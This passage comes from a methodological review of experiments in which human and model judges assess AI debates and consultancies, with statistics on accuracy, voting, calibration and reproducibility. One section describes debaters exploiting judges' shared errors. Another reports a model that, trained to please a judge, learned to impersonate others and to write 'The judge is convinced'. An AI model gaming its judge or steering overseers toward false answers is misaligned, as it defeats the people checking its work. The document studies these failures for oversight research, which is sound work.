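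The comparison is biased toward debate because the debate judges had more practice and were probably better at the task. Everyone did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges knew little more about COVID-19, as their accuracy before the sessions shows, but people with equal knowledge can differ in how well they weigh an argument. Assigning people to the two protocols at random would have avoided this bias.

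### Ten little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each of their 507 participants a single session. They also chose topics on which people's beliefs were weak but often wrong. The topics were ten technologies or discoveries, such as exascale computing, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror molecules.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that exascale computers (which do a billion billion calculations per second) exist or that they don't yet. They then chose between two specific statements. The true one might be that a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false one that it became the first public petascale computer, which is a thousand times slower. They answered the specific question again after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a consultancy with one copy.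 The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, and randomly removed responses from any group that was too large.

| Protocol and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
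| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debate group began below 50% because the researchers made each false specific statement fit the false general belief. For example, a person who thinks exascale computers don't exist is drawn to the petascale answer. People who held the false belief scored 20%, while guessing would have given them 50%. Only 62% of the people who held the true belief chose the true specific statement, so the true belief helped less than the false one hurt, and the average fell below 50%.

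The debate judges' low starting accuracy may also be partly due to chance. Only 38 of the 92 (41%) were right before the debate, compared with about 51% of the consultancy group. People who guess wrong and then guess again will be right half the time on average, so part of the 16-point gain could be a drift back toward 50% that would have happened without the debate.

The gain after debate was significant (p = 0.028) and the small loss after consultancy was not, but as with the mainstream and skeptical judges, this does not establish that the two protocols differ. For human judges with a single session, Carro and colleagues report a direct test only between two versions of debate. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the difference in final accuracy (57.6% versus 48.8%) and about 0.03 for the 19-point difference in the change in accuracy. The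 second difference would probably not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers applied elsewhere.

The pattern of changes is more convincing because it matches the one in the COVID-19 study. About 21% of judges went from wrong to right after a debate and 20% after a consultancy, but 4% went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 23% after a consultancy. In both studies, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges who were right from being persuaded of the wrong answer. Judges with a false general belief were still right less than half the time after a debate.

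Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving accuracy. With debate, it rose from 58% to 68%. After debate, more confident judges were somewhat more accurate. Those who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject expert checked them. Some are debatable. For instance, whether 3D printers can make "human organs" depends on what counts as an organ. A judge marked as wrong may occasionally have been disputing the wording.

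### Models in place of people with beliefs

Recruiting people by belief is slow and expensive, so both teams tried giving beliefs to model judges. Rahman and colleagues described each human judge to GPT-4o, including the person's age, politics and answers about COVID-19, and asked the model to judge as that person. The model judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. But the descriptions did not make the model better at imitating the people in debates. It agreed with their verdicts 66% of the time with a description and 68% without one.

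Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models. Without an assigned belief, the models already knew most of the facts, so debate had little to add:

- GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant gain.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, and by a similar amount after consultancy.
- None of the three small open models improved. Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favored whichever argument came first.

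The researchers then told the models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further toward its assigned belief, so its accuracy when assigned a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%, and GPT-4o also improved. The instructions told models to answer from their assigned viewpoint but also to abandon it for strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict. In the same debates, the accuracy of people with false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%, so none of these models is a safe substitute for them.

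### What a vote can and cannot fix

A team can also reduce errors by asking several judges and taking the majority answer. This works well when judges make their mistakes independently. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time, because at least two of them must err on the same question.

Now suppose judges are still right 80% of the time overall, but one question in ten contains a trick that fools everyone. On the other nine, each judge is right about 89% of the time. Adding judges and taking a majority vote removes the errors on those nine but not on the tenth. If a question fools most people but not all, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge.

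| Number of judges | All errors independent | One question in ten fools everyone | A question that fools 60% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 35% |
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 29% |

Khan and colleagues tried voting with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, raising the randomness of its output so that repeated verdicts on a transcript could differ. With three votes, accuracy in debates rose by four points and errors fell by 19%, which implies a rise from about 79% to 83%. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 79% accurate, would have reached 89%. Using more than three votes didn't improve accuracy further, as we would expect when copies of one model read the same transcript and share most of their errors. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

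Human judges have more varied weaknesses. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time after debates. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 96% of the time. But some of the errors came from the transcript rather than the reader. When the right answer is hard to demonstrate with quotations, every judge sees the same weak case for it. Voting should still remove many of the errors that come from one judge misreading a passage.

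### Voting and deliberation with people

Carro and colleagues used their existing data to test voting, forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They labeled each group by the general belief that most of its members held. The table compares these groups with all 324 individuals from the three experiments the groups were drawn from.

| General belief | One person, before | Majority of three, before | One person, after | Majority of three, after |
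|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 65% | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| False | 28% | 19% | 44% | 42% |

Before the debate, groups in which most members held a false belief did worse than individuals who held one, because voting reinforced the majority's error. After the debate, voting helped the groups whose members were mostly right and had no effect on the others.

Across all 72 groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Carro and colleagues call this one of the largest gains among their panel methods, but most of it came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added about four points. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

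They also had people discuss the debates, which made them more confident but no more accurate. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, groups of two to four entered a chat room for three to ten minutes, where a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Of the 127 participants, 80 were right before the discussion and 79 after it, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another version, each person talked with two models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance. The voting groups reached about the same accuracy without the extra time for discussion.

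### Debaters who look for shared errors

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026), as summarized by Carro and colleagues, argues that judges' shared errors are more dangerous when debaters are trying to find them. A dishonest debater can win by exploiting judges' systematic mistakes, and a recursive debate gives the debater a way to do so because it narrows to a single disputed claim. Under rules like those Barnes and Christiano tested, a debater who knows that people misjudge very small probabilities, for example, could steer the dispute toward a claim that depends on one. A mistake that judges make on only 1% of claims would then affect far more than 1% of debates.

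Training experiments show that models do find such weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem. When the researchers trained a model to please a judge without an opponent, it learned to impersonate others and to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced." Training with an opponent reduced such exploitation, but the full paper reports that the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still declined during debate training.

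Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a remedy. Suppose a trick fools every judge of type A, while judges of type B see through it 80% of the time. If three judges decide by majority vote, a panel with two or three As always fails, and a panel with one A and two Bs succeeds when both Bs are right, which is 64% of the time. The judges therefore have to differ in their susceptibility to the particular trick, and most of them have to be able to see through it.

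Experiments with model judges give some support to this idea. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven models that discussed each debate before giving their final verdicts. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, which combined different models and different described personalities, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (26% against 18%), while in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

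This is weak evidence about human juries. The mixed panels differed in both model and personality, so it is unclear which mattered, and the researchers did not try voting with mixed panels. Enlarging panels from three to seven judges did not significantly improve results, whether or not the panels were mixed.

A team can check for shared errors before it relies on a panel. Three judges who are each right 88% of the time, and whose errors are independent, should all be wrong on about one transcript in 600. If all three read the same 200 transcripts, the team should therefore expect none or one. If it finds five or six, the errors are shared, and adding similar judges will not help much. The team could then look at what those transcripts have in common and recruit people who are unlikely to have the same weakness, for example by screening for beliefs as Rahman and colleagues did.

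Such a check covers only the mistakes that current debaters provoke. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims that people misjudge. They acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not performance against a worst-case debater.

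## Sample size, dependence and error analysis

The statistical significance of the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy at NYU depends on very few verdicts. The published percentages imply that judges got 24 of 154 human debates and 25 of 96 human consultancies wrong. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two protocols were equally good, was 0.04. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised it to 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

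### How many judgments a comparison needs

Before collecting data, a team can calculate how many judgments it needs. It has to guess the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and choose the power, which is the chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the standard formula for each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

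Detecting a difference between 84% and 74% accuracy with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level takes about 256 independent judgments per condition (7.84 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01). Michael and colleagues had 154 and 96 judgments in the two conditions.

The table shows what follows if judges of consultancies are right 74% of the time.

| True accuracy with debate | Judgments needed per condition | Chance that a study of NYU's size finds a significant gap |
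|---|---|---|
| 89% | about 100 | 83% |
| 84% | about 256 | 46% |
| 79% | about 1,120 | 15% |

If the true gap equals the reported gap, an identical study would have roughly an even chance of finding it again, so a failed replication would be weak evidence against debate.

A study of this size can reach significance only if the observed gap is about ten points or more. If the true gap were five points, every significant result in debate's favor would show a gap at least twice that size. The 95% confidence interval for the NYU gap runs from about 0 to 21 points, so a team planning a follow-up should not assume the true gap is ten.

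Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that the gap is real, since they again found a ten-point difference with different judges and AI debaters. Their p-values were 0.001 for the static protocols and 0.048 for the interactive ones. By the formula, detecting a difference between 88% and 78% takes about 217 judgments per condition, and they had about 240 for each of their four protocols.

A power calculation gives too small a sample if it assumes too large an effect. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief. They assumed what statisticians call a medium effect, which is a gap of roughly 25 percentage points when accuracy is around 50%. After the session, their debate judges were only 8.9 points more accurate than their consultancy judges. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 500 people per protocol,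 and they had 92 and 80.

Recchia and colleagues registered their hypotheses, analyses and exclusion rules before their first study. They replaced any participant who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension checks. Setting such rules in advance matters most when a few verdicts can decide the result, because a team that chooses whom to exclude after seeing the data can easily move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04.

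### Why judgments are not independent

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but in practice experiments reuse the same judges, stories and questions. Ten verdicts from one unusually good judge are weaker evidence about judges in general than one verdict from each of ten people.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of judgments per judge, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in verdicts that comes from differences between judges. With ten judgments per judge and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A team that needed 256 independent judgments per condition would need 486 of these.

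In the NYU study, the estimated standard deviation in skill between judges was about five points in human debates and 13 points in human consultancies. These figures imply an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.02 for debates and 0.09 for consultancies. With about eight debates and five consultancies per judge, the design effects are about 1.1 and 1.4.

Michael and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect of each protocol while allowing judges to differ:

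P(right) = σ(β₀ + β₁ₛ + u₀ⱼ + u₁ₛⱼ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Here s stands for the condition (such as human consultancy) and j for the judge. The two β terms are fixed effects, which are the same for every judge. β₀ sets the level for human debate, and β₁ₛ is the change when the condition is s instead. The two u terms are random effects. One is judge j's general skill, and the other is how much better or worse that judge does in condition s than their general skill would predict.

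The estimated β₀ was 1.8, so an average judge would be right in about 86% of human debates. For human consultancy, the estimated β₁ₛ of −0.7 lowers this to about 75%. The difference was still significant (p = 0.0487).

That result makes it less likely that the gap came from a few strong judges who happened to judge more debates. But the p-value is so close to 0.05 that another reasonable model might have given one on the other side of that threshold. The model also has no term for the story, the question or the debaters, although participants debated as well as judged and a skilled liar could affect several sessions.

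Michael and colleagues checked for story effects and question effects separately. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story would vary less than verdicts overall. In human debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories, so they found no sign of a strong story effect. But with only about three human debates per story and 1.5 per question, these checks could miss a moderate effect.

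Khan and colleagues' main test repeats judges and questions much more. Its 953 judgments came from 21 judges and 47 questions, so each judge gave about 45 and each question received about 20. If the ICC for judges were 0.05, the design effect would be 3.2, and the 953 judgments would be equivalent to about 300 independent ones.

That figure is right for estimating how accurate judges are in general, but too pessimistic for comparing protocols. Each judge did about the same number of sessions under each protocol, and each question appeared about equally often under each. A strong judge or an easy question therefore raises accuracy under both debate and consultancy, and most of the effect cancels out in the comparison. The remaining variation is in how much debate helps different judges and how much it helps on different questions.

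There is also some evidence that judges' errors on the same question were not strongly correlated. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Five judges who were each 88% accurate and made independent errors would reach about 99% by simple majority. If a few impossible questions had caused most of the errors, pooling would have helped much less.

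The 47 questions are a small sample of those anyone might ask. If the test behind the published p-values treated all 953 verdicts as independent, the p-values could be somewhat too small or too large. A new team could avoid this by including both judges and questions as random effects in its model. A simpler check is to calculate debate's lead over consultancy on each question and see how consistent the 47 leads are.

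Mixed-effects models can also fail on small datasets. Recchia and colleagues planned to include random effects for participants and questions, but each participant had answered only four questions. Some models did not converge, meaning the software found no stable estimates. Others produced singular fits, which often means the software estimated some source of variation as zero. The team therefore also reported simpler models without random effects, which treat a person's four answers as independent. A preregistration should name a fallback that still accounts for the grouping of answers by person, such as comparing one average score per person.

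Carro and colleagues assigned each participant only one debate. This avoids repeated judges, but the judgments are still not fully independent because all participants judged claims about the same ten technologies. Participants who discussed a debate in the same chat room were not independent either, so the team also ran its tests with the room as the unit of analysis.

### Conditions collected at different times

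Statistical models cannot fully correct a comparison between sessions from different months. The NYU team introduced consultancy in June 2023 and AI debaters in July, four and five months into data collection. The human debates therefore include sessions from the spring, when judges were new, while all the consultancies took place in the summer.

The mixed-effects model adjusts for who the judge was, but assumes that each judge was as skilled in February as in August. Practice could have biased the comparison in either direction. If the people who joined in the summer were weaker or stronger debaters, that would also affect the comparison.

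Since every session has a date, one check is to compare only the sessions from June onward. This would leave fewer human debates and make the result even less certain, but if the gap disappeared, timing would be a serious possible explanation. A better design is to have every protocol ready before the main collection starts and let the software pick one at random for each session, as Khan and colleagues did in their main test.

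Even their study includes a comparison between experiments run at different times. The 60% baseline for judges without a transcript came from a separate experiment in January 2024, on 24 questions that were not in the main test. Debate accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% across batches of questions, so a different batch could shift the 28-point gain by a few points but could hardly explain it.

### Tagging the causes of wrong verdicts

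To find out why judges went wrong, both teams also read the transcript behind each wrong verdict and tagged the error with one or more causes from a list. Khan and colleagues also read the judges' written explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. At NYU, the four authors who did this work had also debated and judged in the experiment.

The table gives the most informative tags. The columns add up to more than 100% because a verdict can have several causes. The numbers of wrong verdicts are calculated from the published percentages.

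| Tagged cause | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong verdicts | 25 | 24 | 104 | 57 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
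| False intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Faulty question or answer key | 4% | 13% | no such tag | no such tag |

In both studies, judges failed most often in consultancy because a liar kept the decisive passage from them, and in debate because the honest debater did not use the best evidence available. Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, debate should improve and consultancy should get worse. They add that dishonest debaters would also improve, so the inference still needs testing.

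The differences between the studies are harder to interpret. The gap between 46% and 67% could be due to chance, because the 46%, from the NYU study, is 11 of 24 debates. Judges were tagged as misled by intuition in 29% of the wrong debate verdicts in one study and 5% in the other. Human debaters may be better than AI debaters at playing on a judge's expectations, or the two teams may have applied the tag differently. Neither error analysis reports how often two people tagging independently chose the same tags.

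The tags also do not establish causes. The readers knew that the judge had been wrong, and they had access to the story, so they could easily find a better quotation that the honest debater should have used. Some tags come close to restating the outcome. A judge who believes a dishonest consultant has, almost by definition, not received enough evidence of the lie.

A bigger problem is that neither team tagged the verdicts that were right. Suppose honest debaters also used evidence poorly in 40% of the 130 NYU debates that judges got right. Judges would then have been wrong in 17% of the debates where evidence was used poorly and 14% of the others, so poor use of evidence would hardly matter. If honest debaters had used evidence poorly in only 10% of those 130 debates, the error rates would have been 46% and 10%. Both cases are consistent with the published finding that honest debaters used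 evidence poorly in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read only the 72 conversations in which people had corrected the model, so their analysis can't show whether people drew out contradictions less often in the 120 where they failed to correct it.

In a more convincing error analysis, two readers who had not taken part would review a mix of transcripts with right and wrong verdicts, without knowing the outcomes. NYU already has some material for the comparison, because debaters filled in a form after every session rating how well each side had used the evidence. They had seen the correct answer by then, so these ratings are not blind either.

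For now, the tags are most useful as a source of remedies to test. Some are easy to try, such as a rule against stopping after one round.

### Calibration and what a confident verdict is worth

A user can't tell from accuracy alone which verdicts to rely on, so researchers also measure calibration, often with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bands by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

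On final verdicts at NYU, judges' stated confidence was off by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates, 16 in AI debates, and 17 in both kinds of consultancy.

This measure is never negative, so random noise makes even perfectly calibrated judges look miscalibrated. In a band of 30 verdicts with a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about six points on average. Human consultancy had fewer sessions than human debate, so noise probably inflated its calibration error more.

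Judges can also score well on this measure by never committing themselves. A judge who always answers 50% when half the answers are right has an error of zero but provides no useful information. When Michael and colleagues included judges' probabilities from every round, AI debate had the lowest error, apparently because judges often stayed between 50% and 60%.

The Brier score avoids the second weakness because it also penalizes vague answers. It can rank groups differently than accuracy does. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read arguments for both answers were slightly more accurate than those who hadn't, but their Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329).

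The most important calibration result from NYU for anyone who wants to use debate is that judges were overconfident in all four conditions when their confidence was above 90%. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, four points above the average for all verdicts. Someone who accepted 1,000 such verdicts might expect at most 50 errors but would get about 120.

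Some of this shortfall probably comes from errors in the answer key, which limited even a perfect reader to about 92.5% accuracy. A judge who understood a story correctly could therefore be 97% sure and still be marked wrong. However, judges knew they were predicting the official answer, so a well-calibrated judge would have allowed for these errors.

The overconfidence undermines one of the safeguards that Michael and colleagues hoped for, which is that a judge who cannot follow an argument can report 50%, and the debate does no harm. This protects the user only if judges recognize when they are confused or deceived. A dishonest debater who leaves the judge 95% confident in a false answer does more damage than one who leaves the judge undecided, because a system that automatically accepts confident verdicts would accept the false answer.

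Carro and colleagues asked participants for their confidence on a scale from 0, "not at all confident," to 100, "extremely confident," so an answer of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. A participant who was purely guessing should answer 0 on that scale and 50% on the NYU one. Confident judges in this study seem to have done worse (75% right at 85 or more) than those in Khan and colleagues' static debates (94% right at 75% confidence or more), but the difference in scales makes the two results hard to compare.

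A team should therefore ask judges for probabilities, and check how often its own judges are right at each level of confidence before setting a threshold for accepting verdicts. To estimate an accuracy of about 88% to within five points, a team needs roughly 160 confident verdicts alone, which is more than the total number of human debates at NYU. To show that confident verdicts are wrong less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 independent ones in a row without an error.

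## What the published record keeps and what it loses

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot write down.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such know-how spreads among scientists. Several British laboratories were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that other scientists had already built and described in print. Collins found that nobody succeeded using only written sources or the advice of a go-between who had never built the laser. Success usually took long contact with someone who had a working one, and some laboratories failed even then.

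In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished know-how that people could write down but haven't from know-how that is hard to put into writing. People may leave the first kind unwritten because writing takes time, because they want to keep it to themselves, or because they don't realize that others lack it. A newcomer can learn the first kind by asking, but learning the second takes practice.

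Oversight experiments involve some know-how that is easy to write down, such as the hourly wage, and some that is harder to explain, such as how an experienced judge senses that a consultant is steering away from part of a story. Khan and colleagues advise researchers to judge some sessions themselves, which lets them learn things they can't learn from reading a paper.

### Where four teams put their know-how

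The table shows where a newcomer can find ten kinds of information about four experiments. "Not found" applies only to the paper or post itself, and a linked repository may contain more.

| | Bowman and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Main text | Main text, without the rate | Appendix | Not found |
| Screening of judges | Not found | Main text, criteria only | Appendix | Not found |
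| Training material | Appendix, instructions | Appendix, advice from feedback sessions | Appendix, outline | Not found |
| Excluded participants | Main text, with scores | Not found | Appendix, number only | Not found |
| Pilot results | Not found | Appendix, without figures | Appendix | Main text |
| Interface | Main text, picture | Main text, picture; code in repository | Appendix, picture | Main text, picture; code on request |
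| Prompts for the AI | Main text | Appendix | Appendix | Main text, description only |
| Transcripts | Appendix, samples | Appendix, samples; repository | Appendix, samples | Not found |
| Individual judgments | Not found | Repository | Not found | Main text, summaries |
| Abandoned variants | Not found | Appendix | Appendix | Main text |

The teams' best records cover what ran on a computer. Three teams published their prompts, which were already files and easy to copy. Most of the gaps concern the work with people, including how the teams found, tested, taught and paid their judges. For example, nobody has a record of what trainers said on the phone.

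Contractors have some of this know-how. Bowman and colleagues left qualification, training and payment to specialists at Surge AI. The three Surge employees who recruited and managed the participants are co-authors, but the paper doesn't describe how they chose people. Khan and colleagues thank three people for helping to run the human trials, which Pareto staffed.

A filled cell can still leave out important details. Khan and colleagues give no criteria or examples for their ratings of judges' written explanations, so another team could follow the same steps and drop different judges. They also don't include the calibration instructions that replaced the confusing score.

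The coding post has the most gaps, but its team was also the most open about failure. The team reported both pilots in full, described the prompts that hadn't worked and listed ideas it hadn't tried. A commenter still asked how the team had selected the judges, and suggested that judges could ask both AIs what to search for.

Later studies moved more material into appendices and repositories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues put the interface, pay, selection process, prompts and sample transcripts in appendices and link to their code and data. They say in the main text that quality filtering left 448 debates and 448 consultancies, but not how many sessions the filter removed or why the two totals were equal. Carro and colleagues also publish their prompts in an appendix and link to their data and code.

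Links can stop working, and the files behind them can change. Michael and colleagues link to a version of their software labeled for the 2023 experiments, so later edits won't change what readers find. They also cite several blog posts through copies in the Internet Archive. The other three teams each link to the front page of a repository, where a later version may have replaced the one they used.

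### Discrepancies that only the raw data can settle

Papers of this length contain small errors, and a reader without the data often can't tell which of two figures is right.

Michael and colleagues report 154 human debates in their main results but 155 in the appendix where they check for story effects. Only 154 makes the four conditions add up to their total of 413 sessions. If there was an extra debate and its verdict was wrong, the gap between debate and consultancy would no longer be significant. Anyone with the full list of verdicts could quickly check which count is right.

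Rahman and colleagues give two p-values for the 4.7-point advantage of debate among skeptical judges. The caption of their main figure puts it below 0.01, while the text gives 0.2 and calls the result not significant. Here the published percentages are enough to show that the caption must be wrong, because a simple test that treats the 216 debates and 221 consultancies as independent gives about 0.3. A reader who looked only at the figure would think debate had clearly helped both groups.

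In the NYU feedback form, one question is whether anything about the interface made the participant's job more difficult. The next question has the heading "Protocol" but the same wording. Either someone made a copying error while preparing the paper, or participants never saw a question about the rules of the debate, and only someone who used the form would know which.

### What traveled on paper

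Khan and colleagues look like a good example of a team learning from a published paper. They adopted consultancy and the hidden story from the NYU group, and fixed the number of rounds partly because Michael and colleagues had reported that judges stopped too early.

However, the NYU paper by Michael and colleagues came out in November 2023, and Khan and colleagues began their first test with human judges on November 9 of that year. Michael and colleagues thank Akbir Khan and two of his co-authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, for comments on a draft. Members of Khan's team had therefore seen the work before publication and could ask the NYU team about it. Their position was closer to that of Collins's successful laser builders than to that of someone working from a journal.

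Carro and colleagues' study is a better test, because they work mainly in Argentina and Europe and have no authors in common with either team. They took the definition of consultancy from the NYU paper and the practice of swapping the order of arguments from both papers. They then ran the protocols with 507 people and got results that fit the COVID-19 study. So a published description was enough for an outside team to set up a working comparison of debate and consultancy. But they used their own questions and single-session judges, and did not try to reproduce the 84% or 88% accuracy of the earlier studies. No independent team has yet shown that published descriptions are enough to reproduce the accuracy of trained judges.

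Data can also be useful to researchers who didn't collect it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts of the 2022 chat experiment and found that, on exam questions, participants who asked the assistant more did worse. Bowman and colleagues print too few of these conversations to reveal the pattern, so the correction was possible only because another team obtained the rest.

The same reanalysis shows that written know-how can be unreliable, because people can be wrong about why they succeeded. Participants in the 2022 experiment wrote pages of notes, and Bowman and colleagues used them to explain the gains. One participant recommended building confirmed facts into the question, for example by asking "Tell me why Maitland was not at the party" instead of whether Maitland was there. Others learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic. Recchia and colleagues taught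 several of these questioning tactics to their own participants, who still did worse than the model alone.

The tactics may still be useful. The 2022 participants had each practiced on 100 questions with the assistant, seeing the right answer every time, while the later participants answered four questions. The later participants may have had the advice without the practice that made it work. Or the advice may never have explained the gains.

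Khan and colleagues ran two tests that bear on how much skill a transcript contains, though they ran them for another purpose. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the NYU group's published debates. Its accuracy rose to about the level of Claude 2.1 when it was trained to give only the correct answer, but fell when it was also trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

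They also trained the model as a debater, on 1,063 speeches by debaters who had won. It improved, but still ranked below Claude 2.0. Adding eight sample debates to a prompt for Claude 2.1 raised its rating slightly, but adding 32 lowered it.

Copying the judges' comments did not help, perhaps because the judges wrote them for the debaters and did not explain how they judged. Khan and colleagues suggest another cause, that language models deliberate poorly and that imitating human reasoning stops them from learning to do it in their own way. The researchers also had to cut each story to less than half its length to fit the debater's training examples. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what a person could learn from the same transcripts.

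Some know-how reached later users through fixes to a dataset, whether or not they read about the pilot that prompted the corrections. While piloting, Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, since as far as they knew nobody had asked people to answer its questions before. The maintainers then fixed the most systematic errors.

### What traveled with people

The same few people appear in most of these projects:

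- Samuel Bowman worked on QuALITY, both studies by Parrish and colleagues, the 2022 chat experiment, the NYU debates, the study by Khan and colleagues and the coding pilots.
- Julian Michael worked on the NYU debates, the coding pilots and the COVID-19 study. Bowman and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both thank Michael for help.
- Ethan Perez worked on the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, the 2022 chat experiment and the study by Khan and colleagues.
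- Shi Feng worked on the coding pilots and the COVID-19 study.

Rahman and colleagues include the person who led the NYU debates, so they are not an independent group that learned the method by reading, though half of them are at the University of California, Los Angeles. Among the studies that compare debate with consultancy using human judges, only the one by Carro and colleagues has no author in common with the NYU group or Khan and colleagues.

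Judges had know-how too. The team behind the coding pilots hired five people who had judged for Khan and colleagues, and reported that they "didn't need much new instruction beyond the basic setup." These judges had been through training, screening and five weeks of pilots. If training and screening sessions took as long as the average judgment, Khan and colleagues paid each of the 30 recruits about $260 in wages before the pilots began. Including the calibration game, they paid roughly $400 for each of the 21 judges they kept.

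A team that can't hire those judges has to pay that cost again and spend its own researchers' time. It will also repeat some of the first team's mistakes.

The rehired judges knew how to question an advocate and report a probability, but they rarely used the search engine, which had not been part of the earlier task. The coding team had no group of new judges for comparison, so nobody can say how much the earlier training helped.

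The researchers' experience didn't guarantee success either. Khan, Michael, Bowman and Salsabila Mahdi, a coauthor of the NYU debates, all worked on the coding pilots. Despite what they had learned from debates about stories, they could not get a model to defend wrong answers convincingly, and the post's author wondered whether they were "missing key tricks." Some of Collins's laser builders also failed, even with an expert at hand.

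The difference in how long the teams took is also hard to interpret. The NYU team took nearly a year from first pilots to final results, while Khan and colleagues ran all ten of their human experiments in 11 weeks. Inherited know-how probably saved Khan and colleagues time, but they also had AI debaters, so they did not need to find people to read the stories or to schedule debaters and judges together.

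Some know-how goes unpublished because writing it up is a chore. The coding team offered to share its code on request, saying that the code needed cleaning up and the team wanted to gauge interest before spending the time. That is reasonable for a dropped project, but the offer lasts only as long as someone remembers how the code works and answers messages.

### When outsiders try to repeat a human evaluation

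Nobody has systematically tried to repeat oversight experiments from their papers. Researchers have tried this with experiments in a neighboring field, natural language processing, where people often rate computer-written text.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues reviewed five years of such evaluations to see whether an outsider could repeat each one, which requires enough information about the design and no prohibitive barrier. They estimated that about 5% were repeatable from public information alone, and about 20% with the authors' help. So about 15% depended on information that the authors still had and could have published. The remaining 80% or so could not be repeated even with the authors' help, because information was missing or the barriers were too high.

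Belz and a larger group of colleagues then looked for experiments that several laboratories could repeat together. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), they report that only 13% of the papers they considered had low enough barriers to repetition and enough obtainable information. They chose some of these, and all but one had flaws that made it doubtful whether repeating the experiment would be meaningful. They therefore decided to standardize the experiments first and then run each new version twice, instead of repeating the originals.

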